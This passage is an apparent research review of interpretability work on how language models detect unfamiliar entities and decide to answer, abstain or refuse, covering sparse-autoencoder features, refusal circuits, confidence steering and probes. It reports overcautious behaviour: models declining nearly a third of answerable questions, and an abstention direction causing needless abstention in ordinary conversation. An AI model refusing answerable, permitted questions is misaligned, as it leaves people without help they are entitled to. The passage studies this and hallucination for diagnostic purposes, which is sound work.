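Suppose a model abstains on 60% of questions about unknown entities and 10% of those about known ones, a gap of 50 percentage points. If copying the value raises the 10% to 12%, then $\rho$ is $0.02/0.50$, or 4%. Che and Li found that only a small fraction of the gap carried over for both published features. The method can detect an effect, since a separately fitted direction for refusal did have one at its natural values.

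The test of the known feature used entities with both a common name and a rare alias. The model answers more accurately when a question uses the common name. Copying the feature's value from the common name to the alias did not recover that advantage, even though both names refer to the same entity.

These results are consistent with the removal experiment. Each feature may be one of several signals for unfamiliarity. That could explain why changing one feature at a single layer has little effect, while deleting its direction everywhere weakens many of the signals. But the near-total refusal under steering is weak evidence that the model normally abstains because of this feature. A 2026 replication on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model also found that steering a single feature did not improve calibration.

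Not every feature that detects unknown names can be used to steer the model. Galeone and colleagues multiplied the activation of their layer 22 feature by up to 50, and the number of refusals stayed the same.

### Less attention to the name

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for how the unknown feature could interfere with recall. When Gemma 2 completes a sentence about Kawhi Leonard, attention heads in early layers gather the parts of the name at its last token. Heads in later layers then extract facts from that token and carry them to the end of the prompt, where the model writes its answer. The fifth head in layer 18, for example, promotes "Clippers" and "Raptors" for Leonard and "reggae" for the song "Boombastic".

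These heads paid more attention to the name when the model knew the entity. Raising the unknown feature at the last token of a known name reduced this attention, and raising the known feature on an unknown name increased it. The strength was 100 in the Gemma models and 20 in Llama, well below that used to produce refusals. With 100 prompts, the researchers compared the average change in attention with the change from each of ten random features:

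| Model | Known feature raised attention significantly more | Unknown feature lowered attention significantly more |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The exception is the best unknown feature in Gemma 2 9B, although the second-best passed nine of the ten comparisons. If the model attended less to the name, it would have fewer facts to report. That alone wouldn't make it say that it doesn't know, because a model without the facts can also make them up.

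### Features that predict wrong answers

Entity features can't be used to detect a mistake about a well-known film, so Ferrando and colleagues ran a separate search for features that differ between right and wrong answers. They used the chat version of the first-generation Gemma 2B and excluded the questions it declined to answer. They measured each feature's activation after the question but before the reply, and ranked the features by a t-statistic, which is the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers divided by the uncertainty in that difference. As before, they chose the feature whose worst result across entity types was best. They left out players this time because the model declined almost all questions about them.

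The chosen feature predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, it is most active on passages such as "The cause of the fire remains under investigation" and on "TBA". It may therefore represent undisclosed information as a topic and also become somewhat active when the model has no good answer. But harder questions may tend to be about subjects on which writers report that little is known, and the feature could be responding to those subjects.

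Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, tried to separate features linked to uncertainty from those linked to wrong answers. They sorted multiple-choice exam questions by whether the model was right and by the entropy of its prediction. They defined uncertainty features as those more active on unsure correct answers than on confident correct ones, and incorrectness features as those more active on confident wrong answers than on confident correct ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found 700 features that met only the uncertainty test, 255 that met only the incorrectness test and 102 that met both.

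They then set features to zero one at a time. Among 137 pure incorrectness features, 68% had almost no effect on accuracy, while removing one uncertainty feature in the last layer lowered it by about 10 percentage points. Removing 55 of the mixed features together raised accuracy from 61.9% to 63.0%, while removing random features gave 62.0%. The activations of three mixed features predicted correct answers with an AUROC of about 0.79. When the model answered only the 53% of questions for which these features predicted a correct answer, its accuracy rose from 62% to 81%.

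The incorrectness features come closest to a signal for confident hallucination, but they are also the least stable. When Patel and colleagues moved the boundary between confident and unsure to the median, only 7.5% of these features in Llama were still classified as incorrectness features. Most of the others moved to the mixed group. They add that their features may reflect a question's difficulty or subject. The fame of a particular name is less of a concern with exam questions than with trivia.

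### Later searches

Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, looked for features that push a model towards a specific wrong answer. They used Gemma 2 9B with dictionaries of 131,072 features per layer. If $u_{\text{wrong}}$ and $u_{\text{right}}$ are the vectors by which the model scores the wrong and right tokens, feature $i$ contributes roughly

$$C_i = a_i\, d_i \cdot (u_{\text{wrong}} - u_{\text{right}})$$

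to the gap between their logits. The researchers kept the 100 features with the largest contributions in layers 23 to 35, and trained a sparse probe on them to detect hallucinations. Its AUROC was 0.93 on new questions from HaluEval, the collection used for training, and 0.80 on TriviaQA. With 100 random features from the same layers, the scores were 0.76 and 0.68.

The features seem to respond to the content of particular mistakes. In the examples, one feature accompanied answers that wrongly gave the year as 1993, and another accompanied confusions such as Edison for Tesla or Einstein for Newton. A feature that promotes "1993" would help detect errors of that kind without indicating whether the model knows the date. The confusions all involve famous people, so fame can't distinguish those errors, but topic could. Chen and colleagues say these features cause hallucinations, but they present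 intervention only as a future possibility.

Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026), in *MoRFI*, studied how training on unknown facts affects a model. They fine-tuned three models on seven sets of questions, with the share of unknown facts rising from 0% in the first set to 100% in the last. They then looked in each model's middle layer for features whose average activation rose or fell steadily as that share grew. They kept only the features whose change ranked among the 1,000 largest in every one of 1,000 resamplings of the data. They then used these features, one at a time, to steer the model trained only on unknown facts.

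| Model | Accuracy after training on unknown facts | With the best single feature steered | After training on known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.1% | 22.7% | 36.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 15.7% | 21.9% | 31.9% |

Steering the best feature recovered between a fifth and two fifths of the lost accuracy, while steering features that training had left unchanged mostly made the model worse. The gains largely carried over to a separate test set. The model trained on known facts could also recall 72% to 87% of the facts recovered by steering the top features. Dimakopoulos and colleagues take this as a sign that training on unknown facts had blocked access to stored knowledge.

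These features may have more to do with places than with knowledge. The relations that improved most were an item's country, its country of origin and a country's capital. Neuronpedia describes one of the leading features in Llama as responding to regions and another as responding to cities and countries. Raising one and lowering the other both helped, so steering doesn't simply push the model towards naming places. It could still help by correcting the kind of answer the model gives, such as whether it names a country or a city. Steering on relations whose answers aren't places would test this.

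A search in a smaller model found a clear feature for abstaining and none for being wrong. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) put 784 questions to Qwen3-1.7B, which declined to answer 147. All 147 concerned events after its training data ended, and nearly all the refusals began with "As of my knowledge cutoff". One of 32,768 features was active on every refusal and on 49% of the wrong answers. In a test on 30 questions the model had answered wrongly, adding this feature's direction made a refusal opening the most likely start to every reply. But the model went on to decline in only about a third of those replies and gave an answer in the rest.

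That feature tracks the opening words of a refusal. The features most specific to wrong answers responded to topics and phrasing. The dictionary captured only about half of the variation in the model's activations, so it could have missed a signal for wrong answers. Kazei also trained classifiers on the question alone, using its words, length, year and subject. A probe on the model's activations beat the best classifier by only 2.4 percentage points at predicting correct answers, which is within the noise, but by 7.4 points at telling refusals from wrong answers. The other searches would benefit from the same control, because it measures how much of a signal could be predicted from the question alone.

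An informal forum report describes a small test of Gemma 2 2B in English and Arabic. The test used 4,697 features that were active for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" but not for the same sentence about an invented person, Michael Batkin. Adding these features to Batkin's sentence at twice their usual strength raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5%, making it the top answer. In Arabic, adding them at twice their usual strength cut the probability of the expected word, "ball", from 18.7% to 5.2%, although adding them at their usual strength had raised it.

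Features collected this way include whatever the model associates with Jordan, so we would expect them to promote basketball even if none of them signalled that a name is familiar. The author also found 106 features that were active for Jordan, Barack Obama and Albert Einstein but not for invented counterparts such as "Zarkon Helmfist". These features might respond to fame or to ordinary spelling. Removing all of them had very little effect on the model's answers.

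## How does a "known" or "unknown" signal become an answer or a refusal?

A feature that separates familiar names from unfamiliar ones affects the reply only if later parts of the model use it. Some researchers have therefore worked backwards from the reply to look for the parts of a model that make it answer or abstain. Units found this way track whether the model is about to answer, which may differ from whether it is able to.

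### A refusal that is on by default

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They first gave it the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without chat formatting. Batkin is not a known athlete, but the model continued with "Pickleball". Sentences like this usually end with a sport, so training to predict the next token rewards a guess. When the researchers asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him.

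To find out what stopped the guess, the researchers replaced the model's MLP blocks with 30 million transcoder features. They copied the attention patterns from the original model and added error terms for whatever the features missed. For a single prompt, they could then calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. They made a graph of the strongest links and grouped features with related meanings by hand. The graph describes the replacement model, so they tested it by changing the features' activity in Claude itself.

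In the graph for the Batkin question, features related to sports push the model towards naming a sport. But features that are active in almost any chat activate a group of "can't answer" features, which push the model towards an apology. Features for unfamiliar names add to this push. The name's own tokens and a general feature for first names activate them, so they too seem to be on by default whenever a name appears. Together, the "can't answer" and unfamiliar-name features outweigh the sports features.

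For Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known answer" and "known entity" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" group. A simplified formula for that group's activation is

$$c = \max(0,\ d + u - k),$$

where $d$ is the default push from the chat format, $u$ comes from unfamiliar-name features and $k$ from known-answer and known-entity features. The model declines when $c$ is large enough to outweigh the push towards an answer. On this account, a high $c$ doesn't require any part of the model to detect ignorance. It is enough that nothing has signalled knowledge.

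The results of the interventions mostly matched the graph. When the researchers activated the known-answer features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they inhibited those features on the Jordan question, the model sometimes replied with words like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". It may not have written a full apology because the prompt had asked for a one-word answer.

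However, activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline the Jordan question. The other interventions worked only when they were strong compared with the features' natural activity, much like Ferrando and colleagues' interventions on entity features in Gemma 2. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. They also say that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they published are successes. The results are good evidence that Claude can decline in this way, but they don't show how often it does.

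### A familiar name with an unknown answer

The same circuit may explain some hallucinations. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. Claude named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. When they asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors, Claude declined to name a paper.

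On the Batson question, the known-answer features were inactive. Activating them made the model invent a paper, and the effect grew with the strength of the intervention. On the Karpathy question, several of these features were active, though less so than for Jordan. Inhibiting them substantially raised the "can't answer" features and eventually produced a refusal. With invented numbers, the formula gives:

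| Question | $d$ | $u$ | $k$ | $c$ | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan's sport | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | correct answer |
| Batkin's sport | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | declines |
| A paper by Batson | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | declines |
| A paper by Karpathy | 2 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | wrong answer |

The "known answer" features are therefore partly misnamed. They were active for Karpathy even though the model had no correct answer, so they respond at least partly to familiarity. The "can't answer" features predict the reply well in all four cases, but they don't identify the one question that the model should have declined but answered.

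Training a model to decline may not solve this problem. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* fine-tuned models on 1,000 hallucinated answers replaced with refusals and 1,000 correct answers left unchanged. Models trained to refuse where their hallucinations had no basis in what they associated with the subject declined only 28% of the questions where their errors did come from such associations. Training directly on association errors raised this only to 33% on new examples. The paper attributes this to the activations behind these errors, which differ too much from one subject to another for the model to learn a common pattern. The Karpathy answer looks like an association error, since the paper it named belongs to his field.

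The default also depends on the model. Kazei found that Qwen3-1.7B attempts an answer by default, and that a wrong answer is an ordinary attempt with the fact missing. Kazei suggests that post-training determines which default a model has. A feature that holds back refusals in one model might therefore have no counterpart in another.

### The margin between answering and abstaining

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the same choice in ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They first collected tokens that begin an abstention, such as the start of "Unsure" or "Insufficient evidence". They counted every other token as the start of an answer. At the end of a question $x$, before the model writes anything, the margin is

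$$\Delta(x) = z_{\text{answer}}(x) - z_{\text{abstain}}(x),$$

where each $z$ is the highest logit in its group. A positive margin favours answering. In one example, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25 on an unanswerable question, so the top answering token was $e^{3.25}$, or about 26, times as probable as the top abstaining one. The sign of the margin matched what the models went on to do in 97.6% of cases.

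The questions came from three collections. One contains open questions with no definite answer, another contains passages that may not include the answer, and the third contains questions that require several documents, one of which may be missing. Across the 30 combinations of model and collection, the margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811, ranging from 0.640 to 0.913. Yet the margin was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions. This share ranged from 11% in Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% in Gemma 3 4B.

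To find the parts responsible, Nguyen and colleagues split the margin into the contributions of individual attention heads and MLP blocks. With the final normalisation held fixed, it is a sum

$$\Delta(x) = \kappa(x) + \sum_k v_k(x),$$

where $v_k$ is the contribution of head or block $k$ and $\kappa$ covers the remaining terms. They gave each head and block a gate between 0 (closed) and 1 (open) that scales its output. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, then added pressure to open every gate and, in a separate run, to close every gate. They called a part "commitment-promoting" if its gate stayed open under pressure to close, and "abstention-promoting" if its gate stayed closed under pressure to open.

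These two groups make up the circuit, which contained between 2.0% and 11.8% of each model's heads and blocks, with a median of 5.2%. About a quarter of the circuit's parts were whole MLP blocks, each with thousands of neurons, so the study can't show whether any single neuron, such as an H-Neuron, affects the choice.

### Late corrections that miss their target

The commitment-promoting parts tend to come in earlier layers than the abstention-promoting ones. By 60% to 70% of the way through the layers, more than two commitment-promoting parts had appeared for every abstention-promoting part, and the counts evened out only near the end. The running total of contributions favoured answering until about 80% of the way through, even on questions that the model correctly declined. Then the total fell sharply on those questions but kept rising for a while on unanswerable questions that the model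 answered. Nguyen and colleagues infer that models build up a bias towards answering and then correct it too late and too weakly.

They tested this by multiplying the output of each group by up to three:

| Group amplified | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Commitment-promoting | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Abstention-promoting | 19.7% | 41.5% |

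Based on the table, weak corrections appear to explain only some of the errors. The unmodified models declined nearly a third of the answerable questions, so their corrections were also too strong in many cases. Amplifying either group of neurons reduced one kind of error but increased the other.

Multiplying the commitment-promoting parts by 10 nearly eliminated refusals of answerable questions, but multiplying the abstention-promoting parts by 1,000 still left many unanswerable questions answered, about as many as multiplying by 100 did. At such extreme strengths, normalisation removes nearly everything except the amplified output, so Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the abstention-promoting parts can't guarantee abstention by themselves. There may be a simpler reason for the remaining answers. The answering group contains almost the entire vocabulary and the abstaining group only a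 few tokens, so a disrupted model will probably favour some answering token by chance. Amplifying random parts by the same factor would test this.

The group names can also mislead. Suppose an MLP block lowers the margin by 3 on unanswerable questions and does nothing on answerable ones. It would be an ideal detector of unanswerable questions, so training would keep its gate open, and the procedure would label it "commitment-promoting". Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the labels reflect how contributions differ between the two kinds of question, not whether they raise or lower the margin. Such detectors could explain why removing the commitment-promoting parts, despite their name, turned abstentions into answers in 31.7% of cases and answers into abstentions in only 3.4%. Removing these parts also lowered the AUROC by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.07 for random parts and 0.03 for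 the abstention-promoting parts.

A small classifier trained on the circuit's contributions made the right choice on 81% of questions, compared with 69% for the margin alone, and declined only 12.7% of the answerable questions. A classifier trained on the same number of parts from outside the circuit averaged about 69%. The circuit therefore contains useful information that the models lose when they add the contributions together.

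These findings concern questions that are unanswerable because of how they are posed or what the prompt leaves out. Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions, such as questions about an obscure but real athlete. A component that detects a missing document may do nothing when the model's own memory lacks the needed fact.

### Different reasons to abstain

Itai and colleagues compared three reasons for abstaining: an ambiguous question, missing knowledge and a conflict with human values. For each, they built pairs of questions from a shared template. For missing knowledge, they paired "Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*?" with the same question about an invented novel, *Starlight Reverie*. For values, they paired requests such as picking a lock on a front door with harmless ones such as drafting a meal plan. They then averaged the difference in activations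 over 64 pairs for each reason and used the result as a direction.

Adding a direction in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B generally made the model abstain more, and subtracting it made the model abstain less. Random directions had no clear effect. Directions computed from unmatched questions, where the two sides came from separate collections, had consistently weaker effects. Separate collections differ in topic and style, and those differences can get mixed into the direction. But the test questions were also matched pairs built the same way, which gave the directions from matched questions an advantage, so a test on unrelated questions would be fairer.

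The directions overlapped slightly. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. At the most effective layers, it was 0.19 between missing knowledge and values, 0.16 between missing knowledge and ambiguity, and 0.09 between ambiguity and values. Two random directions in this model's 2,560 dimensions would typically be within about 0.02 of zero, so the overlap is real. It was enough to affect behaviour. Subtracting the values direction made the model name an invented actress for a film role it had previously said it couldn't recall. Subtracting the ambiguity direction reduced abstention on missing knowledge but hardly affected refusals based on values.

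In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a much larger overlap. They wrote 213 groups of four matched prompts: one a model should decline because it lacks the knowledge, one it should decline for safety, and an answerable version of each. In three chat models and a further-trained version of each, the knowledge and safety directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were closest.

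The choice of prompts may explain much of the difference. Son and colleagues kept a group of four prompts only if all six models declined the two they should decline and answered the other two. Each direction therefore captures the difference between refusing and answering, as well as the presence or absence of a particular reason to refuse. Itai and colleagues chose questions by whether a model should abstain, regardless of whether it did. If refusing has a strong direction of its own, that direction would be part of both of Son and colleagues' directions and make them look alike.

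Further results from Son and colleagues fit this explanation. A classifier trained to recognise safety refusals also recognised knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals recognised safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, where chance is 50%. In the final layer of one model, the direction shared by both kinds of refusal promoted words such as "sorry", while the difference between their two directions separated words like "presently" from "illegal" and "privacy". Son and colleagues infer that a model first settles on refusing and specifies the reason only in its last layers. But a model can't decline a question about an invented person unless earlier layers distinguish that person from a real one, so the late layers may select the wording of a reason that has already been detected.

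Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, looked for a direction shared by three kinds of unanswerable question: those with missing evidence, unsolvable mathematics problems and questions with false premises. The best shared direction captured 55% to 67% of the total squared length of the three separate directions; it would have captured 33% if the three had been at right angles to one another. Adding the shared direction made three models abstain on 88% to 93% of trivia questions they had previously answered, although the researchers had not used any trivia questions to find it.

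The abstention direction's cosine similarity with a direction for safety refusals was between 0.25 and 0.68, depending on the model, and the two directions produced different replies. When Lim and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, adding the abstention direction made it reply that there was no record of such a person, while adding the safety direction made it reply that it couldn't provide information on that. The answer is Cleopatra, and the unsteered model had attempted an answer, so the steered model may have been denying something it could recall. The abstention direction also caused needless abstention in ordinary conversation, and Lim and colleagues leave open whether it represents withholding in general. They also found that changing abstention can affect a model's safety refusals, so developers who adjust one should check the other.

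### From confidence to abstention

In the studies above, the question or prompt usually determined whether a model should abstain. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, instead measured how confident a model was before it had the option to abstain. They gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, 1,000 factual questions with four options each and adjusted the probability of its chosen option to match how often such choices were right. They then asked the questions again with a fifth option for abstaining. They describe the choice with two quantities, the confidence $C$ and a threshold $T$:

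$$P(\text{abstain}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(T-C)/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ controls how gradual the change is. For GPT-4o, $T$ was about 77% and $\tau$ about 20 percentage points. At a confidence of 57%, the formula gives a 73% chance of abstaining, and at 97% it gives 27%.

Confidence predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty or topic did. The fit was still modest, with a pseudo-$R^2$ of 0.106 on a scale where 0 is no better than knowing the overall abstention rate. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, but its accuracy on the rest was only 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything.

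The researchers then steered Gemma 3 27B with a vector for high or low confidence. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when pushed hardest towards low confidence, and 7.0% of the time when pushed hardest towards high confidence. They estimate that about 67% of this effect came from a change in confidence and 26% from a change in the rule that turns confidence into a choice.

That division is less informative than it appears. The researchers built the vector by comparing questions where the model strongly preferred an answer over the abstaining option with questions where it barely did. They also measured the change in confidence by subtracting the change in the abstaining option's probability from the change in the best answer's. Gemma abstains exactly when the abstaining option is more probable than every answer, so this measure would account for much of the effect even if the vector only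 made that option more or less probable. The prediction from GPT-4o's earlier confidence is better evidence, because the researchers measured that confidence without an abstaining option.

They also told GPT-4o which confidence threshold to use, from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more often at higher thresholds, and the confidence measured earlier still predicted which questions it would decline. But it was more cautious than instructed. When told to answer anything above about 46%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of 80%.

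### Confidence after the answer

After answering, a model can also say how confident it is. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether Gemma 3 27B works out a confidence rating only when asked or stores one earlier. They gave the model trivia questions with its own answers, then asked for a rating. Steering changed the rating when applied at the line break just after the answer, mainly in layers 21 to 25, and at the colon just before the rating, mainly in layers 30 to 35. It had no effect at the last token before the answer.

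They then swapped activations between questions with high and low ratings, at the line break after the answer, and the ratings moved towards those of the questions that had supplied the activations. In a short version of the prompt, blocking attention from the colon to the line break changed about 21% of ratings. Blocking attention from the colon to the question and answer changed only about 10%, no more than in a control. The model therefore seems to store an assessment right after the answer and retrieve it later. The probabilities of the answer's tokens explained about 10% of the variation in ratings, while the activations at the line break explained 38%.

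This stored assessment can't cause the decision to answer, because it forms only after the model has answered. A search at the line break could therefore find a unit that tracks doubt well but has no role in refusals. The researchers could also read confidence from the token after the line break, although interventions there had no effect.

### Could an "ignorance" unit be a "refuse" unit?

The signal could track the act of answering or refusing rather than the ability to answer. Most of the evidence above doesn't rule this out, because the two usually change together. The "can't answer" features in Claude look closer to the act, since they stayed inactive on the question about Karpathy. The confidence that predicted GPT-4o's choices is closer to ability, but it is a property of the output, and nobody has traced it to a single unit.

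To separate the two, researchers can compare all four combinations of ability and act. Let $a_{KA}$, $a_{KD}$, $a_{UA}$ and $a_{UD}$ be a unit's average activation on known or unknown questions that the model is about to answer or decline. The effects of ignorance and refusal are then

$$I = \tfrac12\bigl[(a_{UA}-a_{KA}) + (a_{UD}-a_{KD})\bigr], \qquad R = \tfrac12\bigl[(a_{KD}-a_{KA}) + (a_{UD}-a_{UA})\bigr].$$

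Suppose a unit averages 0 on known questions the model answers, 4 on known questions it declines, 1 on unknown questions it answers and 5 on unknown questions it declines. The unit mainly tracks refusal, because $R$ is 4 and $I$ is only 1. The usual comparison, between known questions answered and unknown questions declined, gives a difference of 5, which could be mistaken for a strong signal of ignorance.

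Telling a model to guess, or to decline every question, would supply the two cases missing from the usual comparison, which are unknown questions it answers and known questions it declines. However, a unit might respond to the instructions themselves. Some of these cases also occur without such instructions. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) took true-or-false questions on which models had chosen "Unknown" and asked them again without that option. If a model knows a share $\alpha$ of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy is $P = \alpha + (1-\alpha)/2$, so $\alpha = 2P - 1$. The paper estimates that the models knew the answers to about 32% of these questions, with a range of 5% to 67% across models and question sets. Repeated sampling could identify which questions the models knew.

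The same units should then be tested in a task where not knowing can lead to something other than a refusal. In the experiment with instructed thresholds, Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o that option 5 meant asking a better-informed model for advice. A researcher could similarly let an open model answer, look the answer up or decline. If a unit represents ignorance, raising its activation within its natural range should make the model look up more answers, including some it already knows. If the unit instead drives refusal, the model should decline more often, even though it could have looked up the answer.

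## Are dictionary features better than neurons or simple probes?

Ferrando and colleagues could search for "known" and "unknown" features because other researchers had already trained large dictionaries for their models. Someone with a few hundred labelled questions could instead fit a probe to the same activations with very little compute. In most direct comparisons, the probe detects a concept chosen in advance at least as well as a dictionary feature does, but dictionaries can reveal concepts that nobody thought to label. For tracing how a model reaches an answer, ordinary MLP neurons now seem to work about as well as dictionary features.

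### One feature against two probes

Vicentino's *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* repeated the entity search on Qwen3.6-27B, a model trained to reason before it answers. The best single feature, in layer 31, separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.814. A logistic-regression probe in the next layer reached 0.887, and a difference-of-means probe reached 0.859. As in Gemma 2, the signal was strongest in the middle layers.

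Vicentino calls the feature and the probes statistically indistinguishable. The 95% intervals overlap (0.731–0.898 for the feature and 0.823–0.941 for the logistic probe), but their width is consistent with a test of only 50 or 60 entities of each kind. A test that small could fail to confirm an advantage of several points for the probe. A large advantage for the feature is much less likely. Vicentino concludes that the feature contributes interpretability, not better classification.

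### Why beating random features was not enough

Steering with the single feature did not improve the model's choices about when to refuse. Vicentino then set 200 features, about 0.3% of the dictionary, to zero together. The effect differed from that of random sets of 200 by 4 to 8 standard deviations. When Claude graded the answers, the share of wrong answers about known entities rose from 62% to 77%, and the share of right ones fell from 8% to 0%. The large difference from random sets may therefore be weaker evidence for a mechanism that controls refusals than it looks.

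The random sets test whether the effect depends on which features the researcher removes. They don't test whether the effect is an improvement. Let $C$ be the share of correct answers, $W$ the share of wrong ones and $D$ everything else, mostly refusals. The three add up to 1, so

$$\Delta D = -(\Delta C + \Delta W).$$

Here $C$ fell by 8 points and $W$ rose by 15, so $D$ fell by 7. If the model had instead stopped refusing questions it could answer, $C$ might have risen by 7 with $W$ unchanged. $D$ would still have fallen by 7, so we can't distinguish the two outcomes by counting refusals. Before the intervention, the model answered only 8% of the questions about "known" entities correctly, so the label evidently didn't mean it could answer those particular questions.

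Random features are also an easy control to beat. If 200 features make up 0.3% of a dictionary, the dictionary has about 65,000 features. If 64 of those are active at a given token, a random set of 200 will include an active one less than one time in five, and setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used a stricter control. They compared each feature with another that was in the same layer, was active at the same position, and wrote a vector of matched length. A study using this control would still need to grade the answers.

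In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), raising a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini made the model better at resisting attempts to get harmful replies, but lowered its scores on standard benchmarks. Raising an unrelated feature for philosophy also lowered the scores, and the model claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles, so the damage wasn't specific to refusal. By contrast, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder, in *Where Confabulation Lives*, used sparse projections to find directions for inventing facts about unknown entities, and report that steering along them changes this behaviour with little disruption.

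### Detecting a concept named in advance

A dictionary might do better on tasks other than entity recognition. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared dictionary features with ordinary probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball. For each task, they selected up to 128 features whose average activations differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic probe on them. The ordinary probes, which ranged from logistic regression to small neural networks, used the model's original activations.

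For each task, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the best method on validation data and then measured its score on test data, once with feature probes among the candidates and once without. Choosing by test score would have favoured the larger set of candidates. With up to 1,024 training examples, feature probes were chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including them slightly lowered the average test score.

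The researchers expected features to help most when data was poor, since a dictionary offers ready-made concepts. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class much rarer than the other, and flipped up to half of the labels. They also tested probes on altered inputs, such as text in another language. Features gave no overall advantage in any of these conditions. The likely reason is that an autoencoder computes its features from the activations, so the features can't contain information that the activations lack, and they usually lose some. This reason applies to newer models too, although the results are for Gemma 2 9B and are more than a year old.

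*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both detection and steering on 500 concepts taken from Neuronpedia's descriptions of features in Gemma 2. GPT-4o-mini wrote passages that contained each concept and, as difficult cases, passages that used a related word in another sense. For steering, a language model rated each reply from 0 to 2 on fluency, on following the instruction and on including the concept. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is 0 if any of them is 0.

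| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| Feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |

The features did worse at detection mostly because they were chosen by their descriptions. When the researchers instead chose the feature by testing it on labelled passages, the average AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. A classifier that only counts words scores about the same, so many of the concepts must be identifiable from vocabulary. Whether a model can recall a fact isn't identifiable that way, so the methods could rank differently on that task. The table also shows that good detection doesn't guarantee good steering,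 since the linear probe was near the top at detection but did worse than the features at steering.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that *AxBench* underrated features. They matched features to the tags people had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", kept the 50 best matches from each forum, and tuned the steering strength for each one. With these features, steering Gemma 2 9B came close to the published LoRA score on several forums, but prompting still did better. The comparison favors the dictionary, because they kept only concepts with a well-matched feature, while the LoRA score came from a different list of concepts. Still, the result supports their claim that wrong labels caused much of the earlier failure. They also describe steering with features as "controlled damage", so it is more useful for testing what a feature represents than for running a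 chatbot.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tests for more than correlation. In one part, a method must locate a concept inside the model. The researchers then replace the concept's value with its value on another input and check whether the answer changes as predicted. The best method learned the relevant directions from labelled examples. Dictionary features did no better than "neurons", the paper's term for the plain entries of a hidden vector. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods with nonlinear functions did substantially better in a later contest on the same benchmark. Some concepts may therefore not lie along a single direction, which would be a problem for both dictionary features and linear probes.

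### When nobody has named the concept

According to Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, Kantamneni and Wu's results led Google DeepMind's interpretability team to give dictionary research a lower priority. Peng and colleagues think this pessimism goes too far. In the failed tests, the researcher supplies the concept and the method has to detect it or act on it. In the successes they cite, the researcher supplies a question and the dictionary returns concepts. For example, a researcher may understand surprise without suspecting that it predicts how many people click on a headline.

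The "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku fit this description, because researchers found them by tracing a reply, not by searching for a labelled concept. The entity features fit it less well, since a probe could have used the same labels. The dictionary added more in the search for features that predict wrong answers. The best of those features was also active on text about undisclosed information, which gave a clue about what it was detecting. A probe trained on right and wrong answers would not have come with that clue, although someone could look for texts that score high on the probe.

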